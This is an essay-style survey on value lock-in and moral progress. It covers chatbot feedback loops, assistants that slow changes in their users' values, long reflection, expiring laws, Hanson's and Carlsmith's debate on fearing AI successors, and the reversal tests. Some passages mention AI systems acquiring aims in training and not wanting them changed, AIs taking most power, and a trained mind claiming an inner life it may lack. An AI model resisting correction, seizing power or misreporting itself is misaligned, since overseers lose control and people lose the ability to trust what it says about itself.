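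### Chatbots and their users' beliefs

Lock-in might happen without a ruler imposing it. Chatbots learn from what people write, and people learn from chatbots. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this loop could entrench false beliefs across a whole population.

In one mathematical model of lock-in, several people try to estimate some quantity, and each makes noisy measurements of it. They all report their beliefs to one AI system, which combines the reports and tells everyone the result. The people treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told it. They count their own evidence twice and report their increased confidence to the AI, which returns it to them in its next answer.

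Suppose there are *N* − 1 people and one AI. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂, where 1 would mean accepting the stated confidence in full. The loop amplifies itself if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people, weights of just over 0.1 each are enough to cross the threshold. Early evidence then comes to count for so much that later measurements can't correct it, and the group is certain to end up confident in the wrong value. If the weights stay below the threshold, everyone's beliefs converge on the truth.

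The word "certain" sounds more alarming than it should, because the model counts any value except the exact truth as false. If a hundred people's early errors are independent, most of those errors will cancel out when the AI combines the reports, and the group may get stuck very close to the right answer. The danger is greater when people share a prejudice, which averaging doesn't remove. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than its users.

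Qiu and colleagues next ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The people debated four topics from an internet forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. The authority was supposed to be an expert, but it only summarised what the others believed. On all four topics, opinions started out varied and converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, where the ends stood for opposite extremes. The average opinion on Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy, for example, moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9. The simulation shows how lock-in might happen more than how people behave, because a language model played every part and nobody received new evidence.

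The team then studied WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 real conversations between ChatGPT models and 167,062 users of a website over about a year. They extracted millions of concepts from the messages, arranged them in a tree so that related ones were close together, and measured how widely the users' concepts were spread. Their main tests covered the 2.5% of concepts most closely connected with morality, politics or religion.

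If the loop was reducing diversity, the spread should have narrowed over time. It narrowed among GPT-4 users but widened among GPT-3.5 users. The researchers also expected the trend in diversity to worsen whenever the site switched to a newer model version trained on more recent human data. On their main measure, this happened at all three switches they could test, though for one the result depended on the choice of measure. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures pointed towards less diversity after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

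The researchers call this early evidence, and they aren't certain why the drops occurred. The test is also limited because it mostly measures the range of things people write about. Two users who ask about abortion from opposite sides may mention the same concepts, and a user who starts asking only about tax law has not necessarily changed any opinion. A randomised experiment that tracked people's beliefs would be much more informative.

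### Assistants that look backwards

A personal AI assistant might hold back a change of values by serving its user well. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind model people whose assistants learn their values and, by acting on those values, pull their users back towards the values they used to have.

Let *V* be a person's values, *M* the assistant's picture of those values, and *E* the values that would suit current conditions best. In the simplest version, with one person and one assistant,

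$$\dot V = \alpha(M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda(V - M)$$

The dot means the rate of change. The person learns from the world at rate *w*, and the assistant updates its picture at rate λ. The paper calls α "alignment strength", but it really measures how hard the assistant pulls the person towards its own picture. If conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the person ends up behind them by a distance of

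$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

A stronger pull always makes this gap larger. The authors conclude that no fixed positive strength is best when conditions keep changing. With their default rates of 0.05 for *w* and 0.1 for λ, the equations give these delays:

| Assistant's pull (α) | Steps behind, if conditions change steadily | Steps for the gap to halve after one sudden change |
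|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 14 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 120 | 80 |

Larger simulations, with 1,000 people who also influenced one another, showed the same pattern. After a sudden change, people whose assistants strongly influenced them took much longer to recover. They kept using the assistants because they and the assistants still agreed.

The value lock-in that Tomašev and colleagues describe is a delay in the basic equations. When conditions change steadily, people's values eventually change at the same rate but lag behind. After a single shock, values catch up completely if nothing else changes. A delay could still be disastrous if the world changed faster than people could adjust.

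One extension of the model comes closer to lock-in. If institutions also respond to what people value, they change more slowly when people's values do. When institutions respond at a rate of 0.05, society changes at half the speed that outside conditions would otherwise produce, even without assistants. Assistants with a pull of 0.1 reduce this to a third, and those with a pull of 0.5 reduce it to a seventh.

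The result depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the assistant influences people only by drawing them back, so it never warns them that the world has changed or shows them a good argument. The second is that *E* is the right direction for values to move in. As the authors acknowledge, the model can't distinguish a useful adaptation from a harmful one, such as the erosion of human rights. If the change is harmful, a stubborn assistant might protect people.

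The proposed remedy has the same weakness. The assistant should pull less, and learn faster, when its user is far from *E*. This would help someone whose habits no longer suit the world, but if a government was teaching its citizens to despise a minority, an assistant that treated the new norms as *E* would release its users from their decent old values just when those values were most useful.

### Keeping errors or risking drift

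Locking in humanity's values permanently is risky, but so is leaving them open to change. If people in 1700 had used AGI to enforce their values forever, they would have preserved slavery and the legal subjection of women. People today probably hold some views that are just as bad, without knowing which ones. But if nobody locks in any values, they may drift, or competition may replace them with whichever values spread fastest.

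A simple calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose 60% of a society's moral norms are sound. Each century, it corrects 20% of the unsound ones and loses 5% of the sound ones. The sound share then rises towards

$$\frac{0.20}{0.20 + 0.05} = 80\%$$

so it would be a mistake to fix everything now at 60%. If the society instead corrected 5% and lost 20%, the share would fall towards 20%, and fixing everything now would be much better. Nobody has measured these rates, and measuring them would require some way to tell a correction from a loss.

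People can lock in some norms and not others, though. In the first of these societies, a norm that people don't lock in has an 80% chance of being sound in the distant future, so locking one in helps only if they are more than 80% sure of it. A ban on slavery easily meets that threshold, so on these assumptions, locking it in would improve the future.

A ban on slavery would need careful wording. The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, makes an exception for people convicted of a crime, and southern states used it to lease prisoners to mines and plantations. A machine that enforced the amendment exactly as written would have preserved that exception. A ban written today might protect only human beings and leave conscious digital workers unprotected. A vaguer ban would avoid this, but whoever interpreted it could change its meaning.

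A permanent ban on slavery needs a permanent enforcer strong enough to stop any future slaveholder, and that enforcer could use its power for other ends. The ban would make people's freedom more secure, but it wouldn't by itself make anyone care more about freedom. If citizens obeyed only because machines left them no choice, their values might have got worse since the ban began.

Finnveden and colleagues suggest a middle course, in which an institution resists all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. They add that some stability may be necessary to stop anyone from locking in bad values later. Their approach seems better than fixing a full list of norms, but it moves the difficulty to choosing the procedure, because locking in a voting system also locks in its rules on who may vote.

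### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have both favoured a *long reflection*, in which humanity would first make itself safe from existential catastrophe. It would then spend perhaps many centuries working out what is good before doing anything irreversible on a large scale, such as settling distant galaxies. This delay would be short compared with the billions of years that might follow.

However, someone would have to stop impatient people from going ahead. Hanson and other critics think that enforcing the pause for reflection would itself be a kind of lock-in. Like Bostrom's singleton, the authorities would probably have to control the creation of new kinds of mind. They would also need to prevent unauthorised space travel until the reflection ended. After several centuries without rivals, they might be reluctant to declare it over. They could also influence its conclusions by choosing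 who took part and which proposals were too dangerous to discuss.

Defenders of a pause can answer that if nobody enforces one, the first groups to leave may settle the matter for everyone, which would also be lock-in. They can also make the restrictions narrow. A treaty that banned travel beyond the solar system would leave people on Earth free to argue, experiment and vote. This reply is reasonable for space settlement, where few groups could launch a mission in secret, but less convincing for new minds, which somebody might create on an ordinary computer.

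If Planck was right, and medicine abolished ageing before the reflection began, the same people might debate for a thousand years without changing their minds. A civilisation that forbade every risky experiment might also learn little from a very long reflection, because some ways of life are hard to judge until somebody has tried them.

A society's reflection on its values may not need a formal beginning or end. Finnveden and his co-authors describe a society that first makes itself stable in other respects and then gradually becomes more confident about its values over hundreds of years. Lock-in might not happen on any particular day. People would then not have to hold a single irrevocable vote, but those with doubts would have no obvious moment to object.

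### Laws with an expiry date

In *How to Make the Future Better* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions expire unless people renew them. Thomas Jefferson told James Madison that every constitution and law should lapse after nineteen years, since "the earth belongs always to the living generation". A society of fast digital minds might measure this period in computation performed rather than in years.

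MacAskill's main precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started negotiating permanent ones five years later, and brought those into force four years after that. The temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. He thinks the approach would suit questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have and who may use resources in space.

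Expiry dates work only if the people who benefit from a law can't renew it by themselves. A world government with a ten-year mandate could use those years to secure another twenty, which is how lock-in escape velocity begins. If that government commanded every army, its subjects could not leave a bad agreement the way Intelsat's members could.

Good laws would expire too. Suppose a ban on slavery came up for renewal every nineteen years and had a 98% chance of passing each time. Its chance of lasting a thousand years without a lapse would be only about 35%. Expiry dates therefore make sense for arrangements people are unsure about, but the few norms they are sure of are better protected in other ways.

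MacAskill offers several other ways to keep options open, though he expects many of them to turn out misguided. Governments could make a coup harder by requiring AI systems to refuse to help with one and by buying military AI from several suppliers. A treaty could restrict claims on space resources once the space economy reached, say, 1% of the size of Earth's. He would also like to slow any intelligence explosion. He thinks the leaders of both the United States and China might want this too, since an economy that doubled every six months would threaten their own positions.

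One of MacAskill's methods for slowing it down shows how hard it is to avoid one kind of lock-in without risking another. A country with a large lead could pause at the critical moment because its rivals would be too far behind to overtake it, but it might also be able to dominate the world. MacAskill recognises this, and prefers that power be divided among several companies within the leading country, divided among a coalition of democracies, or shared through a fully global project. Each additional partner would make a takeover harder, but would also have to agree before anyone slowed down.

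## Judging change by present values

Leaving a society's values open to change makes sense only if the changes are likely to be improvements. Most people in liberal democracies think past changes were improvements, and they can point to the end of legal slavery, votes for women and the spread of religious toleration. But they would probably have much the same impression if their society's values had changed at random.

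### Why random change looks like progress

Imagine that a society's moral outlook consists of many yes-or-no values, such as whether one person may own another, or whether a grown daughter must obey her father. In each generation, every value has a 10% chance of flipping to the opposite answer, and the better answer has no advantage. Let *A*ₙ be the average share of values on which people agree with a generation *n* steps away. One step further on, they agree about a value if they agreed before and it stayed the same, or if they disagreed before and it flipped:

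$$A_{n+1} = 0.9A_n + 0.1(1 - A_n) = 0.1 + 0.8A_n$$

People agree completely with their own generation, so *A*₀ = 1, and it follows that

$$A_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + 0.8^n)$$

The formula works in both directions, because the same flips separate two generations whichever one starts from.

| Generation | 10 earlier | 5 earlier | 1 earlier | Today's | 1 later | 5 later | 10 later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
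| Agreement with today's values | 55% | 66% | 90% | 100% | 90% | 66% | 55% |

Someone who scores every generation by today's values will find that agreement has risen from 55% ten generations ago to 100% today and is about to fall. She will call the rise progress and the fall a loss, but people ten generations ago could have drawn the same curve with themselves at the top. The 55% is barely above chance, since two unrelated sets of answers would agree about half the time.

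In *Whither Moral Progress?* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky explains the argument of his sceptical character Subhan that a random walk will look like inevitable progress to anyone who measures progress by distance from their own position. He jokes about a person who sees that the past grew steadily more like the present, and predicts that the future will be even more like the present than the present is. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel calls this mistake the "Local Pinnacle Illusion" in *Has Civilization Made Moral Progress?* (2012). Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed making decisions that would look good after a great deal of moral progress. In *"Moral progress" vs. the simple passage of time*, he reports a similar objection from readers, who asked why they should care what later generations would think if the changes are just random.

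The argument shows that people would have an impression of progress whether or not values changed at random, so the impression is not evidence of progress. It doesn't show that values do change at random. People's ability to imagine wiser descendants isn't evidence of progress either. Yudkowsky is unsure about the moral status of chimpanzees and easily imagines a later civilisation that condemns his own for how it treated them, but he could imagine this whether or not morality had ever improved.

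### What would count as evidence

Schwitzgebel suggests looking at the shape of the changes. In his 2012 sketch, he simulated opinion on a set of moral issues, each on a scale from −1 to +1. In one version, opinion on each issue moved randomly by up to 0.3 in either direction each period, and the most extreme positions were as likely to come in the middle of the run as at either end. In the other, he added a steady push of 0.1 per period towards a fixed answer. Many more issues then showed a consistent trend, and the most extreme positions tended to come at the beginning and the end.

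He returned to the idea in *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (2025), where he looks for two signs of progress. One is *directionality*, meaning that cultures far from the right answer tend to move towards it. The other is *magnetism*, meaning that cultures near the right answer tend to stay there. For example, democracy would be magnetic if societies that came to value it rarely gave it up.

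A commenter on Yudkowsky's post proposed the simpler test of counting how often each value has been reversed. Under the flipping model, such a count needs a long record to be useful. Over ten generations, or about 250 years, roughly 74% of the values would flip no more than once even though nothing guided them. A historian who studied only the period since the American Revolution would therefore see mostly one-way change and learn little from it. Over a hundred generations, only about one value in 3,000 would flip so rarely, so if historians found that most values had changed just once since ancient Athens, they could rule out this kind of drift. Schwitzgebel guesses that opinion since the 1600s would look fairly progressive and that a chart going back to antiquity would look more random.

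Trends can also persist for a while without leading anywhere. One of Schwitzgebel's readers pointed out that a random walk with momentum, in which each step makes another step in the same direction more likely, could look like an arc. Comparing separate cultures would help distinguish the two, since random momentum should carry them in different directions. But few cultures have been separate for long, and those in contact copy one another.

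Moral opinion could move in a real direction and still get worse. When a reader asked whether the test could tell progress from decline, Schwitzgebel agreed that a steady trend is at best a *necessary* condition of progress. Industry and markets may have pushed moral opinion the same way for centuries regardless of its merits, much as competition once spread farming. Another reader observed that if Iran kept restricting women's rights for two hundred years, its record would also show a consistent trend.

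History could therefore refute the theory that values change at random, but it can't show that values have improved unless people judge the changes by some standard. Yudkowsky adds that a believer in progress should be able to explain how people who lacked an ideal came to have it. One of his commenters offered a case where this is fairly easy. Suppose people have always thought that anyone with a mental life as rich as theirs deserves equal treatment, and they discover that a group they had despised has one. Their principle stays the same, but their conduct improves because they know more, and knowledge is less likely than fashion to cycle.

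### Hanson on fear of the future

Robin Hanson is more interested in the downward half of the curve. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (2023), he says that most people are vaguely optimistic about the distant future until someone describes it to them in plausible detail, when they become deeply uncomfortable. He thinks that much of the current fear of AI is this discomfort. People want AI systems to share their values, but he argues that their own descendants were never going to, for three reasons:

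1. Human cultures can take very different forms.
2. Over the past 100,000 years, cultures have changed at rates that roughly followed the rate of technological and economic change.
3. That rate will probably rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so.

If he is right, people with very different values will arrive soon, perhaps soon enough to live alongside people alive today and have more power than they do. In the flipping model, a fiftyfold acceleration would fit ten generations of change into five years.

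Hanson sees three main differences between this future and a sudden takeover by a single AI. In the takeover, the successors are made of metal instead of flesh, the change is faster, and the AI is less likely than a whole society to respect the property of obsolete humans. He doubts that the first difference matters much. In Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), he attributes people's willingness to treat AIs as alien partly to prejudice against "a metal mind" and partly to fear of change.

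He also thinks the fear is dangerous. He says that if people had understood what was coming, they would have voted against most of the changes that produced the modern world. He believes they did this with nuclear energy about fifty years ago. If long-term change has been good on the whole, people owe that partly to their ancestors' ignorance. But the flipping argument removes the most obvious reason for thinking that the change has been good.

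Hanson's third premise is doubtful for a world without AI, because it is hard to see what else would make the economy change fifty times as fast. People also form many of their values when young and live for decades afterwards, which slows cultural change. Without AI, the same changes might take centuries, and nobody alive now would have to live alongside the people those changes produced.

Some of his readers replied that they generally welcome new technology but object to AI because it might kill everybody. Hanson answered that they assumed human descendants would share far more of their values than AIs would, but couldn't say much about why. One reasonable answer is that future humans will need air, water and food, and most will have parents or children they love. A human society that lost all interest in music and democracy would still want a breathable atmosphere, whereas the automated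 companies in Critch's story would not.

### Carlsmith's replies

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes Hanson's complaint seriously in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024). To "other" someone is to treat them as an alien outsider. As Carlsmith reconstructs it, Hanson's argument is that people fear future AIs more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more violent and to have values that would make the future worthless. On this reading, Hanson thinks neither expectation is true, so the extra fear is arbitrary favouritism.

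Carlsmith agrees that people have often mistaken harmless differences for dangerous ones, but points out that some differences are dangerous, and that it isn't prejudice to fear a neighbour who likes murder. Hanson expects AIs to resemble people because companies will design them for jobs people now do, and he expects laws to restrain AIs as they restrain people. Carlsmith thinks that a system could fit a human job without having human values, and that laws may not protect people once AIs have most of the power to enforce or break them.

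Carlsmith finds Hanson's claim about future humans more troubling. If people today would find their descendants' world worthless even after careful thought, that seems like a reason to worry more about the descendants, not less about AI. Hanson's readers may feel it would be wrong to interfere, because they are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force Greek values on them. Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad of the process that gave them their values, and that even beings whose only aim was to create suffering would be glad nobody had prevented their existence.

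He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they left later values alone. If someone could explain to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might come to agree, in which case preventing abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. Hanson therefore seems to hold both that the Greeks would still be horrified after reflection and that people today should follow their example.

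Hanson could defend restraint as a rule that every generation has reason to accept. Each would give up control over its successors in return for freedom from its predecessors, and someone who didn't know which generation she would belong to might well agree. But she would probably want an exception for successors who planned to kill her. She might also refuse if she expected values to get steadily worse.

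In *An even deeper atheism* (2024), Carlsmith turns part of Hanson's argument against Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky has claimed that value is fragile, meaning that a future could lose nearly all its worth if its rulers' values lacked just one important element. For example, minds that never got bored might repeat a single perfect experience endlessly. The usual argument is that two sets of values can agree in familiar cases but lead to very different outcomes when someone pursues each to the limit. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agrees about most everyday choices with a negative utilitarian, who cares only about preventing suffering. Given unlimited power, the classical utilitarian would fill the universe with bliss, while the negative utilitarian might prefer it empty.

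The argument applies to humans as well as machines. Carlsmith has friends who see nothing wrong with endlessly repeated bliss, so they should count as paperclip makers from Yudkowsky's point of view. Someone who followed this reasoning all the way would trust no one else, and not even her future self, since a book or a love affair might change her values slightly by tomorrow. Yudkowsky doesn't go that far, but to stop earlier he needs a further claim, such as that most humans would agree if they thought long enough.

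Carlsmith suggests that much of the apparent danger comes from imagining *anyone* with unlimited power. People have never shared exactly the same values, and they live together partly because no one can overrule the rest. A reader of his essay pointed out that ordinary population growth adds people who don't share one's values and reduces one's relative power, yet few people feel threatened by it. Carlsmith warns, though, that a balance of power among machines would be little comfort if all of them were indifferent to humans. Hanson is right that anyone who thinks slightly different values would ruin the future should also fear her great-grandchildren. But someone who mainly fears unchecked power can consistently fear a superintelligence more than a grandchild.

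### Lewis on the power of one generation

A generation that wanted to stop its values from drifting might try to fix them in its descendants. C. S. Lewis attacked this ambition in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is the power of some humans over others, and of earlier generations over later ones. He imagined an age, perhaps the hundredth century, that could make its descendants whatever it pleased. Later people might have wonderful machines but would be "weaker, not stronger", because their ancestors had already decided how they would want to use those machines.

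Lewis did not object to teaching children morality. He believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and thought every major culture had partly recognised it. Traditional teachers had to obey this law themselves, and he compared them to old birds teaching young ones to fly. The "conditioners" he imagined would treat values as something to manufacture, more like poultry-keepers who raise birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. In his view, moral reform must start from within the inherited morality, and those who stepped outside it would have only their own impulses to guide them.

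In *On the abolition of man* (2024), posted on the EA Forum, Carlsmith answers that Lewis confuses creating someone with particular values with changing the values of someone who already exists. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about paperclips. Someone diverts it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty. This is very different from breaking into Alice's house and altering her brain while she sleeps. Nobody has overridden Bob's wishes, since he had none before he existed, and he is glad to be alive. He is also as free as anyone else, even if his creator could predict his choices, because everyone's values come from causes they didn't choose.

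Carlsmith argues that no one can avoid influencing others' values. A small child has no settled outlook for parents to respect, so they have to shape one. If an entire generation refused to influence the next one's values, it would leave them to chance and to natural selection, which also produced smallpox and parasitic wasps.

He concedes that AI developers can't always claim to be choosing Bob over Alice. A system might acquire aims during training, as they repeatedly adjust it, and not want them to change those aims. If it deserves moral concern, later adjustments could resemble brainwashing. He thinks altering a mind by force can be justified to stop a murder, but not to convert a peaceful neighbour who likes stacking paperclips in her backyard.

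These replies answer the charge of slavery better than they answer the worry about power. Carlsmith himself mentions a dictator who populates the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. None of the copies complains, but most people would still think the dictator had done something terrible. This may be partly because he has left nobody able to notice his mistakes. In the flipping model, a generation that stopped all further flips would think it had saved the future from decline, no matter how many of its own values were wrong.

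### Cohen on keeping what exists

In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen defends a milder partiality, a bias towards keeping valuable things even when something more valuable could replace them. A reviewer of his collection *Finding Oneself in the Other* lists three grounds for the bias. People may value something because of their relationship to it, as a widow values her wedding ring. They may value it as the particular thing it is, so that a slightly better fresco on the same wall would not make up for destroying the old one. And they may think it right to accept some things as given instead of treating everything as material for improvement.

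A large enough gain in value can outweigh this bias. Suppose a conservative of this kind will replace something only if the new thing is at least 20% more valuable. If an old library is worth 100, he will refuse to demolish it for one worth 110 but will accept one worth 130. Once the new library is standing, he would refuse to give it up for one worth 150. Under Cohen's principle, people in different centuries should therefore protect different things, because different things exist for them to conserve.

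Philosophers disagree about what justifies such a bias. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, distinguishes three explanations: existential, attitudinal and object-affecting conservatism. He finds problems with the first two that he thinks the third can solve. McPherson, in *Existential Conservatism*, defends an appreciative attitude towards the world as people find it, but argues that Cohen's politics don't fit with it. Cohen was a luck egalitarian, which roughly means he thought it unjust for people to be worse off through bad luck. Accepting the given world gratefully is difficult while trying to correct everything in it that is due to luck.

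Cohen's view helps explain why people might mourn a change without thinking that it made the world worse overall. If a language disappears because its speakers' children prefer a more useful one, something irreplaceable is lost, even if the children are better off. But the view protects only things that are valuable, so it gives no reason to preserve a long-established injustice. Anyone who uses Cohen's view to oppose a change therefore still has to show that the thing under threat is worth having.

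### The reversal tests

Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suspect that many people resist change because they are biased towards the way things are. In *The Reversal Test* (2006), they describe an experiment in which subjects imagined a disease threatening 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% preferred the certain option. Another group faced the same choice, described as 400 certain deaths or a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, and 78% preferred to gamble. Any change brings gains and losses, so people who give losses extra weight will reject some changes that are good on balance.

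Bostrom and Ord's main example is a safe treatment that would make everyone more intelligent. Many people expect it to do more harm than good, perhaps because people would become bored more easily or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these people to consider a treatment that would make everyone slightly less intelligent. Most would reject that too. They must then believe that present intelligence is at or near the best level, so that a small change in either direction would make things worse. Since very few of the possible levels could have this property, they need to explain why the present one does. This is the *reversal test*. If they can't give a reason, status quo bias is a likely explanation for their view.

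Bostrom and Ord accept that people can sometimes give a good reason for keeping things as they are. Evolution has probably made the human heart about the right size for the human body. But this argument is weaker for intelligence, because evolution favoured whatever helped people reproduce on the savannah, and a larger brain needed food that was often scarce. Change may also be more trouble than it is worth, as switching to centimetres perhaps is for Americans who measure in inches. Or the possible losses may be much larger than the possible gains.

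The *double reversal test* is meant to deal with reasons like the last two. Suppose a poison that nobody can remove gets into the water and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Doctors can offset the damage with a treatment that permanently raises intelligence, and nearly everyone would want them to. Years later, the poison is about to disappear, and people will then become more intelligent than they ever were unless someone prevents it. Hardly anyone would favour adding new poison to keep intelligence where it was. If people would accept the higher level here, with all the adjustments it requires, Bostrom and Ord see a strong initial case for giving them the treatment even if there had never been any poison.

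A critic can object that people refuse to add the poison because poisoning people is wrong, so their refusal doesn't show that they welcome the higher intelligence. It would be fairer to ask whether they would be sorry to see the poison disappear. Most probably wouldn't be, so the test survives this objection. Cohen's conservatives are a harder case because they can oppose change in both directions without believing that the present level is best. They want to keep a particular thing, which any replacement would destroy. This is a good reply when the thing is a fresco, but it is less convincing for average intelligence, which few people cherish for its own sake.

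Another difficulty arises when the change is in people's values. A man who thinks his great-grandchildren would be wrong to care either more or less about animals than he does fails the reversal test unless he can explain why his own level of concern is right. If he scores outcomes by how well they agree with his own values, he has a ready explanation, because a change in either direction lowers the score. This is the same curve as in the flipping model, with his own values at the peak. The test is useful only if he has some more basic standard, such as how much animals can suffer, by which his own concern might turn out to be too low.

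### Successor minds that flourish

Suppose that over the next few centuries people have fewer and fewer children while conscious digital minds multiply. Nobody kills or coerces anyone. The last humans die in comfort, and their successors go on making music, doing science and loving one another for millions of years.

If the successors share only 55% of today's values, that alone does not show that anything has gone wrong, because in the flipping model human descendants ten generations from now would share no more. Someone who thinks only welfare matters should find nothing to regret. For a conservative like Cohen, the end of humanity would be a loss even if the successors' lives were better than human lives. But his conservative bias has limits, so he might have to accept the replacement if their lives were vastly better.

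Suppose, as a reversal test, that the Earth already belongs to flourishing digital minds, and somebody proposes to replace them gradually with equally happy humans. Many people who dislike the idea of digital minds replacing humans would dislike this too, so they can't be objecting because humans are better. They seem to share Cohen's view that a flourishing population should not give way to another merely because the other would do as well.

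The double reversal test is less reliable. Suppose a plague leaves everyone infertile, and humans create digital minds to inherit the world. A doctor then finds a cure, but there is room for only one population. Hardly anyone would switch off the digital minds to make room for human babies. By Bostrom and Ord's reasoning, this suggests that it would have been good to create digital minds and let them replace humanity even without the plague. But people may refuse because the digital minds already exist and want to live, which is no reason to create them in the first place. This problem doesn't arise in the poisoned water example, because the same people are alive throughout.

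All of this assumes that the successors flourish. In *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* (2018), Paul Christiano asked which systems would be good successors, and separated this question from whether an AI deserves moral concern. A cruel king's suffering matters, but it would be a mistake to give him the world. Christiano noticed that people who are relaxed about being replaced tend to think of AIs as humanity's children. He thought comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. An automated soft-drinks company that spread through the galaxy pursuing a goal loosely related to profit might have no more claim to the future than an AI that only makes paperclips.

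In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, argued that succession by digital minds or augmented humans is inevitable. He reasoned that no authority speaks for all of humanity, that researchers will work out how intelligence functions, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will eventually gain the most power. He encouraged people to see such successors as their offspring and take pride in them. Dan Faggella, who organised a symposium on the subject in San Francisco in June 2025, is more selective about successors. He wants a "worthy successor", one so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it decide the future of life, and he regards consciousness as essential.

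Sutton's argument is about what will happen, and even if it is sound, it gives no reason to be pleased. In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Jan Kulveit offered a less flattering explanation of why people hold such views. People who work on AI, or watch it advance, find it painful to think that it may end in disaster. He expects ideas that relieve this pain to spread, including the idea that replacement would be noble or unavoidable. This could explain why the view is popular among people who build AI, but it doesn't show that the view is false. A similar explanation could apply to its opponents, who may find it comforting to believe that humans are irreplaceable.

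Critics have a better argument, which is that nobody currently has a reliable way to tell whether a machine is conscious. A mind trained to please people might describe a rich inner life whether or not it had one. Humanity would lose little by waiting to find out, for the same reason that it would lose little by a long reflection. If it handed over the world too early, it might bring about Ord's dystopia of machines that cannot feel, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

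## Standards for calling a change of values progress

One needs a standard to judge whether digital successors would have better values than humans, or whether people today have better values than their ancestors. Philosophers have proposed several. Most of them lead to the same conclusion about famous cases such as the abolition of slavery, but their conclusions differ on less familiar cases.

### Change, direction and improvement

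Suppose a survey scores four societies' opposition to slavery from 0 to 100, and the scores are 10, 30, 50 and 70. A century later they are 30, 50, 70 and 90. Opposition has risen in all four societies, but they disagree as much as before. If all four had moved to 40 instead, they would have converged without changing the average. Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress* describes the history of moral opinion as "change, not convergence", because it isn't obvious that opinions vary less now than they did thousands of years ago. Neither pattern can be called progress without an explanation of why a higher score is better.

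Beliefs, conduct and institutions can also improve separately. Thomas Jefferson wrote that slavery was wrong, but he kept hundreds of people enslaved. Mauritania abolished slavery in 1981 but did not make slaveholding a crime until 2007, and some families went on holding slaves. A landowner may pay his workers only because the law makes him, while still believing he ought to own them.

Progress in one respect may come with decline in another. Many of the countries that freed their slaves in the nineteenth century built factory farms in the twentieth. Someone who cares a great deal about animals could accept that these countries came to treat people much better and still think their conduct got worse overall. People disagree about how to weigh such changes against each other, so a claim of moral progress is easier to defend when it specifies what improved.

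### Closer to the truth

*Moral realists* believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, and that people can know some of these moral facts. On this view, values improve when they come closer to the facts. Sceptics reply that people's moral beliefs come from emotions, culture and natural selection, and that none of these tends to produce true ones.

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* (2016), the philosopher Michael Huemer argues that societies all over the world have been moving towards liberal values, by which he means the moral equality of persons, respect for individual dignity, and opposition to gratuitous violence and coercion. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. In 1800 no country was a democracy by modern standards, and now about half are. Slavery was once legal in many societies and is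 now illegal in every country.

Huemer doesn't think these changes look like random drift, because they fit together, have continued in the same direction for centuries, and have reached nearly every society. Genetic evolution is far too slow to explain them. Racial segregation in the American South, for example, ended in the 1960s, too quickly for differences in birth rates to be the cause. Economic explanations tend to cover one issue at a time. Industry may have made slavery unprofitable, but then it would be a coincidence that women won the vote and governments gave up torture in the same few centuries.

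He finds the same pattern in science. The Iroquois once believed that the continents formed when a muskrat piled mud on a turtle's back, and other peoples had other stories, but geologists everywhere now accept plate tectonics. People with even a weak ability to detect the truth should eventually agree on it. So if liberal values are roughly correct, societies should converge on them.

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, offers a rival explanation that needs no moral facts. Most people dislike being abused by those in power, so majorities demand better treatment whenever they are strong enough to get it. Cofnas thinks hunter-gatherers did this long ago when they overthrew their dominant males, and that farming later restored hierarchy. On this account, the recent trend is partly a return to older norms. People also empathise more readily with strangers as societies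 become safer, which helps to explain concern for animals, who can't demand better treatment themselves. Self-interest and empathy would push societies in a liberal direction whether or not liberalism was true.

Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, answers the objection that the trends are a coincidence by pointing out that they influence one another. Countries that trade and share information copy each other's norms. People who have rejected one form of inherited rank may notice that they have no good reason to keep another. He also suspects that selection bias and a Western perspective make the trend look smoother than it was, but he doesn't dismiss it as a coincidence.

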